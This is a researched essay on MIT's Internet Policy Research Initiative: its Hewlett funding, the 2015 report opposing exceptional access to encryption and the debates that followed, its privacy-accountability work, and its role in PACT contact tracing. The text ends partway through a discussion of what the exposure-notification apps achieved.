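# The MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative: how it tries to shape technology policy, and its record

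## What the Initiative is and how it expects to influence policy

The MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI) is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies the rules governing computers, networks and data, and tries to improve them. It is based in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), but also involves faculty from the social sciences and the management school. The group's page in the university catalogue, *Internet Policy Research Initiative*, lists six research areas: cybersecurity, privacy, networks, critical infrastructure, people's experience of the Internet, and "machine explanation and accountability", which concerns how automated systems can account for what they do.

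IPRI is based on the idea that technology policy should improve when computer scientists and policy experts work on the same questions. That idea is hard to test in IPRI's case, partly because IPRI began as one piece of a much larger project, a foundation's attempt to create a whole field of experts at once.

### A grant with a deadline

The money came from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a California charity started by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard. In March 2014 its president, Larry Kramer, and two colleagues asked the board for $4 million a year over five years to build a field of cybersecurity policy. Field building means funding people, institutions and meetings to create a new area of expertise, rather than to achieve one policy outcome. In *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014) described government and industry spending heavily on immediate threats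 while almost nobody thought about long-term policy. Intelligence officials, engineers and activists had little contact and used different words for the same things. Most people interviewed for the proposal could name only one or two experts they would turn to for ideas.

The Hewlett Foundation's board approved the $20 million. Over the summer the foundation discovered that it had to pay out more that year than it had planned, or lose a one percent tax rate on its earnings. According to Kramer's account for the foundation, the extra spending could reach $50 million, all of it before December 31. The board put $5 million towards Ebola relief in Africa. In November the foundation announced that the remaining $45 million would go to MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, in grants of $15 million each, which increased the programme from $20 million to $65 million in eight months.

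Kramer gave several reasons for choosing universities. They could support analysts who were independent of government and industry, and they would train the next generation. The three he picked already had strong researchers, but they were scattered across departments and lacked the money and impetus to work together. New centres would also give other funders somewhere to start. Finally, few other institutions could quickly put $15 million to good use, a reason closely tied to the year-end deadline.

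Within weeks, *Hewlett's Is Upping Its Bet on Cybersecurity* (2014), an article in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, welcomed the new field but complained that academics work very slowly and that overhead costs consume grants. It recommended reversing the order by giving the large grants to policy organisations that can move fast and smaller ones to universities.

Two years later, the consulting firm Camber Collective heard similar doubts from people in the field. For the Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), Camber interviewed more than 30 people, roughly half of them Hewlett grantees. It judged the results of the three $15 million grants unclear, in part because the grants needed more time, and questioned whether any institution was ready to spend that much money efficiently. Meanwhile, a $380,000 grant to Harvard had produced a report that Camber considered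 influential. The comparison is a little unfair to MIT, because training a generation of experts takes longer than writing a report.

### MIT's plan, its director and its later money

Each university took a different part of the problem, and MIT took measurement. Its researchers would develop metrics and models of how large digital systems behave and why they fail, then turn these into advice. In the 2014 announcement, MIT compared cybersecurity to environmental policy without any way to measure atmospheric carbon or any science of what it costs to reduce it.

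The group has gone by several names. Hewlett made its grant to the MIT Cybersecurity Policy Initiative. When the university held a launch event in March 2015, the student newspaper, The Tech, called it the MIT Cybersecurity and Internet Policy Research Initiative in *New cybersecurity initiatives launched* (2015). By May 2017 MIT was using the present name, which suits a group that also works on privacy and artificial intelligence.

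Daniel Weitzner has led the Initiative from the start, and his MIT CSAIL staff page, last updated in September 2025, still gives his title as founding director. He is a lawyer by training who spent most of his career in Internet policy. He was deputy policy director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and helped found the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation in Washington. He also ran public policy work at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. In 2011 and 2012 he was President Obama's deputy chief technology officer for Internet policy. In that role he was responsible for the administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a proposal that predates IPRI and so is not part of the group's record.

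Hewlett's founding grant ran for 60 months from November 2014. In June 2021 the foundation added $1 million for a further year. The foundation's public entry for that award, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2021), describes the money as "bridge funds" to keep IPRI's research, teaching and outreach going while MIT settled long-term funding. By then IPRI had taken a central role in the policy work of MIT's new Schwarzman College of Computing.

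Companies also became involved through the Future of Data, Trust, and Privacy initiative, which CSAIL and IPRI launched together in April 2021 with Weitzner as co-director. They joined this shared programme rather than IPRI itself. MIT News' *MIT launches new data privacy-focused initiative* names Capital One and the insurers American Family Insurance and MassMutual among its founding members. Boeing, Raytheon and the other companies that appear in accounts of the 2015 launch belonged to Cybersecurity@CSAIL, a separate programme that MIT unveiled on the same day. According to the MIT Future of Data, Trust, and Privacy initiative's *Governance*, every participating organisation has a seat on an executive committee, which brings industry's data problems to the researchers and gives input on conference agendas. This role lets companies influence which problems the researchers hear about, but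 gives them no say in the researchers' conclusions.

Inside Philanthropy and Camber criticised Hewlett's funding years before these companies joined, and nobody appears to have published a similar criticism of the company memberships. But Garcia and colleagues at Hewlett warned in their 2014 memo that company money skewed think tanks' work towards how government action affects industry, and left their results open to attack as biased. The same worry applies to a university group that discusses data rules with regulators while insurers and a bank help to set the agenda.

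### The steps from research to policy

IPRI's theory of change, its account of the steps by which its work is supposed to produce the result it wants, begins with a problem Weitzner described to the Washington newspaper The Hill in November 2014. He said policymakers faced "growing urgency, but no metrics and little science" (*MIT wants to set drone cybersecurity policy*).

The remedy, as MIT describes it in the catalogue, is a cycle. IPRI's researchers meet policymakers, companies and civil society groups at conferences, in closed meetings and during campus visits, and learn how a new technology affects social values such as privacy or safety. They use what they learn to redirect their engineering research, then return to the policymakers with options based on sound technical knowledge. Students work alongside them throughout and learn to think about policy while they do research.

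Every step in this cycle depends on something that may not be true.

IPRI's meetings with officials are useful only if the officials have time for academics and trust them. All the former policymakers whom Camber interviewed had deep reservations about academic research on cybersecurity. They said that in office they had almost no time to read, and that when they needed an expert they called someone they already knew. This supports IPRI's preference for meeting people over just publishing, but it also makes the director's contacts very important. Camber's interviewees repeatedly named Weitzner as a "translator", someone fluent in both technology and policy, and several credited his standing in Washington for part of the success of IPRI's 2015 report on encryption. If that is right, IPRI's successes may owe more to Weitzner than to its model, and another university could copy the cycle without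 getting the same access.

Researchers can learn which values are at stake only if the people they hear from hold the full range of them. Camber found that policymakers and others saw the network of experts, including most of those with Hewlett funding, as left of centre. Conservative interviewees said that even the encryption report had barely reached their side, because of the perceived bias of its authors and of MIT. A researcher who mostly hears from people of one political outlook may mistake their concerns for society's.

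The initiative also needs academics to redirect their research, which can hurt their careers because universities tend to reward work inside a discipline. One widely respected expert at a university with a $15 million grant told Camber that he could not get tenure because no department had a place for work like his, and that he would never advise a student to follow him. IPRI responded with grants, which can start such work but do not change what tenure committees reward. In 2017 it gave $1.5 million to five projects across the campus, according to MIT News' *New funding enables work on Internet policy and cybersecurity for key infrastructure*. The economist Andrew Lo and the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan planned a platform for safely collecting data from many parties, so that firms and markets could better judge the risk of cyberattacks. This is close to the measurement MIT had promised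 in 2014. Lawrence Susskind, a professor of urban planning, proposed a guidebook for negotiating with people who attack a city's infrastructure.

The Initiative's biggest assumption is that policy goes wrong because people lack technical knowledge, not because they disagree about what they want. The last part of the cycle, when researchers return with options, depends on this assumption. Weitzner's favoured example at the 2015 launch was the Stop Online Piracy Act, which Congress debated while he was in the White House. The bill would have made Internet providers block pirate sites by using the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Eighty-three leading Internet engineers wrote to warn that this could do great damage. MIT News reported that Weitzner respected their intuition but pointed out that they had offered no formal model of how the domain name system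 interacts with the rest of the Internet, and no account of how people would behave. One of the new group's goals was to build such models.

The bill is an odd example to use, because Congress shelved it in January 2012 amid mass online protests, without the missing model. Camber's interviews also suggest that politics can matter more than expertise. Nearly half of those interviewed said that experts often get to meet officials, who then ignore them, and one Washington insider explained that technical voices "are outweighed by politics". A good model may still settle a dispute about what a system can do. When people want different things, it can show them the trade-offs of each choice, but it won't resolve their disagreement.

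IPRI teaches information policy to engineers at MIT and runs a joint course with Georgetown's law school. This training looks like the safest part of its plan, though graduates who understand both technology and policy can change policy only if someone hires them to work on it.

### What Hewlett's final evaluation found

Hewlett planned to close its Cyber Initiative at the end of 2023, after ten years and $163.6 million, and hired the consultancy Informing Change to evaluate the results. The *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) draws on internal memos, outside surveys of the field, earlier evaluations, and grantee and survey data that Camber had collected. It also draws on interviews with foundation staff, a sample of grantees, consultants to the programme and people at other foundations.

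They found that enrolment in cyber programmes had risen at the universities with Hewlett grants, that other universities had started their own programmes, and that more students were graduating each year. Interviewees gave Hewlett at least part of the credit. But demand for people with expertise in cyber policy was still low, and one expert thought that helping them find jobs needed more attention. Universities can add courses but have much less control over whether a congressional committee or a regulator opens a post.

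IPRI exists to close the gap between technical and policy experts. Informing Change reported that grantees saw some real progress in narrowing this gap but said it persisted. Interviewees disagreed about whether better communication had improved policymakers' understanding of the issues.

These findings deserve some caution. Hewlett commissioned the study of its own programme, and the evaluators relied heavily on grantees, who had reason to be grateful. Their list of interview groups does not include policymakers, whom the programme was meant to inform, whereas Camber had at least spoken to six people with experience of making policy in government. IPRI received two of the 344 grants studied, worth $16 million together, or about a tenth of the total spending, and the executive summary gives no separate results for MIT. The study can therefore support the claim that Hewlett helped a field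 to grow, but it provides very little evidence about IPRI in particular.

The Hewlett Foundation was more confident than its evaluators. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, it called its programme "indispensable" to the new field, but admitted that this was harder to prove because "attribution is notoriously elusive", meaning that it is hard to tell how much of an outcome one organisation's work caused. Hewlett asked whether its grants had created interest in cyber policy or benefited from interest that was growing anyway, and concluded that they had done both. That is probably true. Garcia and colleagues noted in 2014, before any of the grants, that Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had already stirred enormous public interest. But Hewlett's answer leaves open how much credit anyone should get, and credit is even harder to assign to one group at one university,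 whose researchers usually argue alongside companies, campaigners and other academics.

Showing that IPRI changed policy on encryption, privacy or AI requires identifying what IPRI itself produced (excluding what its members did in other roles), who used it, what policy changed, and what else could explain the change.

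## Encryption: the 2015 report against built-in government access

In July 2015, eight months after Hewlett announced IPRI's founding grant, the initiative helped fifteen computer scientists and security experts publish *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report on encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The report examined whether technology companies could safely provide exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities with legal permission to read encrypted data. It concluded that exceptional access would badly damage security, and that legislators should reject it unless somebody produced a concrete design and answered some two dozen questions about it.

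Officials in the United States and Britain had called for built-in access. In October 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that police with a valid court order often could not read the evidence they were entitled to. He wanted companies to design a "front door" for investigators into their products from the start. Three months later, after the murders at the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris, the British prime minister, David Cameron, said his country should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a signed warrant.

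Neither man explained how such access would work, so Abelson and colleagues had to guess at the requirements. They tested these on two imagined cases, a worldwide messaging app and a locked smartphone.

### The objections

Many modern messaging systems create a temporary key for each exchange and delete it afterwards. This practice, called forward secrecy, prevents someone who later steals a key from reading earlier messages. Exceptional access would reverse this practice. In the most commonly suggested scheme, the app makes a second, encrypted copy of each temporary key and sends it with the message. An escrow agent, an organisation trusted to hold keys for the police, has the one private key that decrypts all the copies.

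Suppose two people exchange 1,000 messages at a steady pace over two years while a thief records the encrypted traffic. If the thief then breaks into the messaging company, forward secrecy ensures that he finds no keys to the old messages and can't read any of them. With escrow, a thief who steals the escrow agent's private key can unlock every copied key and read all 1,000 messages, along with the recorded messages of anyone else whose keys the agent can unlock. Even if the police needed to look back only one year and the agent destroyed anything older, the thief could still read about 500.

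MIT News reported that Weitzner compared this to leaving sensitive letters in the filing cabinet of an unlocked office instead of shredding them. In many current systems, handing over a key would also let an outsider forge messages as well as read them, because the same temporary key both hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it.

Abelson and colleagues also objected to the added complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test access features, and testing would be harder because police would use the features in secret. The best evidence for this concern comes from telephone networks. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on the interception features in a Vodafone exchange in Greece and listened to 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months. Abelson and colleagues added that the National Security Agency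 (NSA) had found security problems in every telephone switch it tested that was built to meet wiretapping rules, but their source was a private communication from a former NSA official to Susan Landau, one of the report's authors.

A store of keys to everyone's data would attract criminals and foreign spies. Engineers normally protect valuable secrets by keeping them offline or splitting them between several holders, but Comey's investigators wanted access quickly, which makes both precautions impractical.

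Abelson and colleagues thought the greatest obstacle might be jurisdiction. If a British company's app has users in China, must the company let the Chinese police read their messages? Would French and German firms buy a product that the American government could open? A key supplied by the FBI and installed in every phone sold in the United States would not open phones that travellers bring in, and criminals could get their software from a country that did not cooperate. They acknowledged that answering such questions took more than technical expertise.

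The objection about forward secrecy is the strongest because it hardly depends on predictions. Any method that lets the police open old messages defeats the purpose of forward secrecy. The arguments about complexity and stores of keys concern how likely a disaster is. IPRI's first important report supported them with experience and past cases, but had no formal model or estimate of the probability. Weitzner had similarly complained that the engineers who opposed the Stop Online Piracy Act had sound intuitions but no formal model.

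### Whose report it was

Five of the fifteen authors were at MIT: the professors Hal Abelson and Ron Rivest, the network manager Jeffrey Schiller, the doctoral student Michael Specter, and Weitzner. The other ten included researchers at Columbia, Cambridge, Johns Hopkins and Microsoft. MIT News wrote that Weitzner "spearheaded" the work as IPRI's director, and the library record for *Keys Under Doormats* lists him as the paper's advisor. In their acknowledgements, the authors describe a more modest role for IPRI, thanking it for helping to convene them and produce the final version. They also credit Alan Davidson, then at the think tank New America, with an important part in the early discussions.

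Most of the argument was also much older than IPRI. In the 1990s the American government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which it would hold a master key. In 1997 at least ten of the 2015 report's fifteen authors, though not Weitzner, published a study of this and similar schemes, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. The study found that nobody knew how to run key escrow safely on a large scale and already identified the loss of forward secrecy as a weakness.

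IPRI brought together a group that had mostly worked together before, and helped it update its argument when encryption became a political issue again. This work is useful and fits a model built on contact between experts and officials, but it is quite different from the new research that MIT had promised.

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015) says that its authors' earlier study helped policymakers decide against mandating government access. Elsewhere it attributes the end of key escrow to industry pressure during the dotcom boom and resistance from the European Union. Both accounts may be true, but together they show that a technical report may explain little of a policy outcome.

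### What happened in the United States

Two days after the report came out, Comey testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee with Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates, and then alone before the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Intelligence Committee printed the whole report in its hearing record, along with letters from the American Civil Liberties Union and a software industry group, which is firm evidence that the report reached legislators.

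The IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, noticed a change of tone at the hearings. The administration said it did not want to hold any keys itself and would leave the solution to the companies. The report could not have caused this in two days. The new position made the report's main request harder to meet, since Abelson and colleagues had asked officials for detailed requirements that outsiders could analyse.

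The outcome closest to the report's advice came that autumn. The Obama administration decided at a Cabinet meeting on 1 October not to force companies to decrypt messages, according to AppleInsider's *Obama administration opts to avoid mandatory decryption for law enforcement requests*. A week later, Comey told the Senate that the administration had dropped its plans for a law for now (The Washington Times, 2015). A White House spokesman said the government was talking to companies and "is not seeking legislation at this time" (International Business Times, 2015). The report may have contributed, but the administration had only postponed seeking a law, and it kept pressing companies to help.

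In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple modify the operating system of an iPhone that had belonged to one of the terrorists who attacked San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and technology companies, civil liberties groups and dozens of technologists supported it in court. The FBI then dropped the request because somebody else had unlocked the phone, so the court never settled whether Apple had to help. The request only partly resembled the schemes that Abelson and colleagues had studied, because the FBI wanted help with one phone rather than a permanent store of keys. Apple replied that other police forces would soon demand the same help.

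Congress did not settle the matter either. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill in 2016 that would in effect have banned encryption without exceptional access, and a 2018 House bill would have stopped the government from ordering such access, but neither became law.

Congress had also asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to help resolve the impasse. After 18 months, their committee published eight questions for judging any proposal (National Academies, *New Report Proposes Framework for Policymakers to Address Debate Over Encryption*, 2018). Several, on cost, oversight and the effect abroad, resemble those in the 2015 report. That may be because Landau sat on the committee, or because anyone who studies the subject arrives at similar questions. Hewlett helped to pay for this study too, so it is not entirely independent evidence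 of the 2015 report's influence.

The committee agreed that government access would weaken security to some degree. But it also said that a lack of access hampers investigations, and it did not take a side. FCW's *Inconclusive encryption report straddles ongoing policy debate* (2018) pointed out that the committee had deliberately avoided firm conclusions.

### Did the technologists give up too soon?

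Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepts much of the technical case. In *Wicked Crypto* (2019), he wrote that researchers have shown that safe exceptional access faces serious problems with no known solution, but that this is a strong hypothesis, not a proof that such access is impossible. He also thinks that calling a system "secure" is partly a value judgement, because no system is perfectly safe and people must decide how much extra risk to accept in order to solve more crimes.

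Abelson and colleagues paid little attention to the likely gains for law enforcement, calling them "at best minor and tactical" without measuring them. Rozenshtein expects larger gains, because most criminals use ordinary products and most police forces cannot afford to break into them. The Manhattan District Attorney's office alone seized over 2,000 encrypted smartphones between 2014 and 2017. But the police figures also have problems. The FBI said it had nearly 8,000 phones it could not open, then admitted that errors had inflated the number more than fivefold. Better measurement of how often encryption stops an investigation would have helped both sides, and Hewlett had funded MIT to do this sort of work.

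Rozenshtein also criticizes the culture of the field. He quotes Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer admired by privacy campaigners, who told colleagues in 2016 that work on access for law enforcement had become "a kind of a taboo" and that they should break it. If researchers avoid a question because their peers disapprove, their agreement that it has no answer is weaker evidence. Matthew Green, who co-wrote the report, disagreed. In a post quoted by Boing Boing (2018), he wrote that cryptographers love "crazy problems" and doubt large key escrow systems because they have thought about them.

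Ray Ozzie, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, gave them a specific proposal to examine, called CLEAR. Each phone stores its own decryption key, encrypted so that only the manufacturer can unlock it. Police with a court order send the encrypted key to the manufacturer and get back the working one. The phone then opens but can never be used normally again, which preserves the evidence and makes secret searches difficult. CLEAR applies only to devices, not to messages in transit, so it avoids the objection about forward secrecy.

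At a meeting at Columbia, another expert, Eran Tromer, found a flaw in Ray Ozzie's scheme. Criminals could prepare a decoy phone and trick the police into trying to open it, and the manufacturer's reply would contain what the criminals needed to unlock a different phone. Steven Bellovin, who co-wrote the 2015 report, attended the meeting and explained in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) why he did not consider the scheme a step forward.

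Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, then assessed CLEAR using seven of the Academies' eight questions. They found the plan too incomplete to answer most of them, and noted that anyone who stole a manufacturer's key could open all of that manufacturer's phones. They wrote that a safe version was possible but not plausible. Four of the five reviewers had signed the 2015 report, so they were hardly neutral. Still, they examined a real design, and the flaw was the kind of hidden mistake predicted in the 2015 report.

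A harder challenge came from two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018) called a global key held by governments "catastrophically dumb", conceding much of the 2015 report. They suggested that a messaging service could silently add the police to a suspect's group chat or call. The messages would stay encrypted, but the police would receive them too. Nobody would need to keep copies of old keys, so the thief in the example above would gain nothing from the 1,000 earlier messages.

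In *Exceptional Access*, Landau (2018) praised Levy and Robinson's six principles, which included openness and protecting users' trust in the provider, but thought their proposal broke them. The app would have to hide a participant from its users, although end-to-end encryption is meant to keep out silent listeners. It would also need a more complicated way of agreeing keys, with more room for error. In May 2019 a coalition of 47 signatories agreed, warning in their *Coalition Letter to GCHQ on Ghost Proposal* (2019) that the change would undermine the systems that show users whom they are talking to.

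This reply is convincing about trust, but its argument differs from the one about stored keys. Whether a democracy may require a company to deceive a suspect, as telephone companies do when they allow a wiretap, is largely a political question. Levy and Robinson also asked that people be able to work on the problem without being "vilified", which suggests that others shared Preneel's impression.

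Several of the report's authors favour lawful hacking, in which the police exploit flaws that already exist in a suspect's device. This creates no new weaknesses in other people's devices. Rozenshtein objects that small police departments cannot afford it, and that it gives governments a reason to keep flaws secret instead of having them fixed.

### Australia, Britain and the order to Apple

Other governments acted without waiting for technologists to agree. In 2018, Australia passed an act that lets its government issue technical capability notices, which order companies to redesign their systems to help with decryption. According to Rozenshtein, a notice cannot require a company to remove electronic protection that it has applied itself, so the extent of the power is unclear.

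Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, passed the year after *Keys Under Doormats*, lets the government issue technical capability notices. Early in 2025 the press reported that the government had used one against Apple, targeting Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature keeps the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices, so that Apple cannot read the data. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that February. Abelson and colleagues had asked whether a mandate might lead to less use of encryption altogether, and in this case it did, because Apple removed the stronger protection instead of building a way around it.

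The 2015 report's question about jurisdiction also turned out to matter. The judges in the later court case, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), recount that Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, which would have exposed Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Privacy campaigners believed the new order covered only British users, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

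The government had told the public that it followed Levy and Robinson's principles, one of which is that "transparency is essential". Yet it refused for almost two years to say whether the notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected this secrecy and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). A government spokesperson replied that the notice only required Apple to keep its years-old ability to help the police, and that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions.

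The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. In late November 2026, new customers in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection.

### How much credit IPRI deserves

IPRI can fairly claim a part in producing the report, and the Senate received it within days. It is much less certain that the report changed a decision. The most likely case is the Obama administration's retreat from legislation in October 2015, but technology companies and civil liberties groups also opposed a mandate, and the government had no design to put into a bill. Those opponents would have made their case without IPRI, and so would most of the people who wrote the report, probably, since they had done so in 1997.

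Officials in Washington, London and Canberra could all read the same report, yet the American government held back while the British and Australian governments passed laws. The technical facts were the same everywhere, so the difference probably lies in politics. For example, most of the companies that would have had to comply are American, and they have more influence at home. Weitzner's contacts were also in Washington, and the people Camber interviewed gave those contacts some of the credit for the report's success. The report most likely gave American officials who already had doubts a respectable technical reason to wait, but it did not stop governments that had decided they wanted access.

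## Privacy: draft laws, contact tracing and rules on data use

Much of IPRI's privacy work draws on an idea older than the group. In *Information Accountability* (2007), Weitzner, Abelson, the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee and three other computer scientists argued that debates about privacy focused too much on who can access information and too little on how people use it. In the journal version a year later, Weitzner and colleagues (2008) went further, writing that access controls and encryption could no longer protect privacy.

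Access controls protect a database only until someone with permission copies the data. Other people can then combine the copy with more data and work out things that nobody agreed to reveal. The proposed remedy was information accountability, which slides from MIT CSAIL define as the ability to find out how someone used information and to pinpoint any improper use.

Suppose a hospital lets a billing clerk open a patient's record to charge her insurer. A contractor gets a copy and sells it to a firm that screens job applicants, and an employer turns the patient down because of her diagnosis. The hospital's access controls worked as intended, since the clerk was allowed to open the record, but they didn't protect the patient.

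In an accountable system, a patient's medical record would include a rule that software can read, for example that a diagnosis may be used for treatment and payment but not for hiring. Every organisation that handled the record would log what it used and why. A program would check each log entry against the rule, allow the use for billing, flag the use for hiring, and explain the result in ordinary language so that the patient could take it to a regulator. Part of this has been built. According to a grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding, a project supported by the National Science Foundation produced working systems that check data use against machine-readable rules and explain their conclusions.

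The log is the weak point, because an employer who wants to hide discrimination can read the diagnosis on a screen and write down another reason. The check also comes after the harm, so it deters misuse only if a law punishes it. Weitzner and colleagues therefore asked for new laws as well as new systems.

Weitzner and Abelson later defended encryption in *Keys Under Doormats*. That is in slight tension with their earlier view of it, but the two positions are compatible because encryption keeps out people who have no right to the data, while accountability governs how people with that right use it.

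### Drafting privacy laws

Weitzner's best-known attempt to put privacy principles into law also came before IPRI. The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the White House published in February 2012, set out seven principles for companies that handle personal data. These included that people should have some control over what companies collect, and that companies should use data in ways that fit the context in which people gave it. The latter is close to the idea behind information accountability. The Obama administration asked Congress to turn the principles into law and released its own draft bill in 2015, but Congress never passed it.

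Later attempts have also failed. In June 2024 a House committee cancelled its session on the American Privacy Rights Act at the last minute. The Free State Foundation, a think tank, cited a report that Republican leaders objected to letting individuals sue companies under the act. By then 20 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws. In early 2025 the United States still had no general federal privacy law, and members of a new House working group were looking for a framework that could "get across the finish line", according to an announcement quoted by the Free State Foundation.

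Better technical knowledge would not have settled whether people should be able to sue, which is a dispute about power and money.

IPRI's own contribution to privacy law was a course in which engineers and law students studied together and drafted bills. MIT and Georgetown University's law school ran it from 2015 to 2019, with Weitzner and Abelson teaching the MIT half. When it began, The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that the students would write model privacy laws for states. Weitzner told Catherine Caruso, who wrote about the course for MIT, that when he worked in the White House he had needed more technically grounded research and had struggled to work out whom to hire.

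Each year about 15 students from each university trained for a day at MIT, then split into teams of two engineers and two lawyers. At the end of the semester the teams presented their bills in Washington to a panel that at various times included senators, federal trade commissioners, company policy staff and campaigners. One team compared the federal law on access to electronic communications with the privacy policies for Google's Nest thermostat and Amazon's Echo speaker, and concluded that police could, without a warrant, learn a great deal about life inside a home. Another team wrote a bill on when police may obtain location data from people's devices. Georgetown Law's *Joint course* lists body cameras, broadband providers and the surveillance of immigrants among the other subjects.

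Weitzner told Caruso that some of the proposals had interested state policymakers and legislators, and that law reviews at Yale and Harvard had published others. But Caruso names no state or legislator, and no law that used a student's text. Georgetown Law's *Clinic Students Team Up with Privacy Center and Immigrant Rights Group* (2020) describes students testifying in Maryland's legislature in February 2020 for a bill to protect immigrants' driving licence data, but they did this through a law clinic, after the joint course had ended. Unless a better record appears, it is safer to credit the course with training about 30 people a year than with changing any law.

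### How PACT's contact tracing worked

In 2020, when health officials could not keep up with COVID-19, IPRI's director was involved in work on a far more widely used technology, which became known as exposure notification. Contact tracers ask infected people whom they have been near, but people cannot name strangers they stood near in a queue. The project, PACT (Private Automated Contact Tracing), aimed to let phones record such encounters without recording who or where anyone was.

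*Privacy-Preserving Automated Exposure Notification* (2020), by Canetti, Kalai and colleagues including Weitzner and Rivest, sets out the team's protocol. Each phone picks a new random secret, called a seed, every day. About every 15 minutes, it combines the seed with the time to produce a code that looks random, and broadcasts this "chirp" by Bluetooth. Nearby phones store the chirps they receive for up to 14 days.

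If the phone's owner tests positive, a health authority allows her to upload her recent seeds to a public database. Other phones download the seeds, work out which chirps each one produced, and look for matches among the chirps they received. All the matching takes place on people's own phones, so whoever runs the database can't learn who met whom. With 1,000 new cases a day in an area, each phone would need to download only about 180 kilobytes a day.

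The scheme protects infected people less well. A phone that finds a match can reveal when the encounter happened, and someone who met only one person at that time will know who was ill. Canetti and colleagues therefore designed a second scheme, CleverParrot, in which infected people upload a disguised version of the chirps they heard instead of the seeds they used.

Say Alice's phone has the secret seed *s*. It turns the current time into a number *h* and broadcasts *h* to the power *s*, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back to *s*. Bob's phone receives this chirp. When he later tests positive, it picks a random number *r*, raises both *h* and the chirp to the power *r*, and uploads the two results. Alice's phone raises the first result to the power *s*. If the answer matches the second, somebody who was near her is infected, but because *r* is random and secret,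 she can't tell which of that day's chirps that person's phone received. The drawback is that each phone would have to download about 1.8 gigabytes a day, ten thousand times as much as in the simpler scheme.

Canetti and colleagues defined precisely what privacy should mean in a contact-tracing system and proved that their schemes provide it under stated assumptions. The 2015 encryption report contained no comparable definition or proof.

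### Did PACT pioneer the Apple and Google system?

On 10 April 2020, Apple (2020) announced that it and Google would build Bluetooth exposure notification for their phones. Weitzner's biography at Trusted Future, an organisation he advises, says PACT "pioneered" the design the two companies adopted, but the dates make this hard to accept.

Edouard Bugnion belonged to DP-3T, a mostly European team that described a similar protocol in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020). According to AppleInsider's *Profile of Apple-Google contact tracing API reveals how project started*, Apple called Bugnion back on 21 March, and by 5 April it was willing to invest in the project if Google joined. Apple may not have needed persuading. 9to5Mac, summarising a CNBC report, wrote that Apple already had a small team studying contact tracing when Bugnion got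 in touch.

MIT announced PACT, its contact-tracing project, only in the same week that Apple and Google announced theirs. MIT News' *Bluetooth signals from your smartphone could automate Covid-19 contact tracing* still described working with the two companies as a "next step". Marc Zissman of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, who led PACT with Rivest and Weitzner, said in the article that Apple's system for finding lost devices had inspired the project, so at least some of the influence ran from Apple to MIT.

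Other US groups could also claim credit for the design. In *Researchers working on 'contact tracing' say they welcome Apple and Google's help*, Morris (2020) credited the first public description of the anonymous system to Scott Leibrand of the project CoEpi and James Petrie of Covid Watch, a group based at Stanford. Leibrand said that other teams had independently come up with nearly identical designs, and that it was unclear which had influenced the companies. Covid Watch said it had been working for two months and had talked with both companies before their announcement.

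A different group published a proposal, also called *PACT* (2020), on 7 April. Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*, wrote that Apple and Google followed that group's guidelines. Several of these researchers work at the University of Washington, where the rival PACT began, so institutional loyalty may bias their account as well.

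Dave Burke, who ran Android engineering at Google, told CBS News' *On the trail of COVID-19* that academic institutions in the United States, Europe and Asia deserved the credit. Canetti and colleagues also claimed less than the biography does, describing their work as "among the first" and the other teams' similar schemes as concurrent. The phones did not use CleverParrot, MIT's more original idea.

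### What the apps achieved

Elder and colleagues counted systems built on Apple and Google's software in 28 American states and at least 38 countries. The largest estimated benefit comes from England and Wales, whose app launched in September 2020. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the app's warnings prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in a year.

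Kendall and colleagues produced these figures with a model, not a trial. They started with the number of warnings and the share of recipients who later reported a positive test. They estimated how early the warnings arrived, how far people cut their risky contacts and how many further infections each case would have caused. Data on behaviour were scarce, so they assumed that people cut risky contacts by 60 percent at first and by 40 percent after the Delta variant arrived. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 450,000 to 1.4 million cases prevented.

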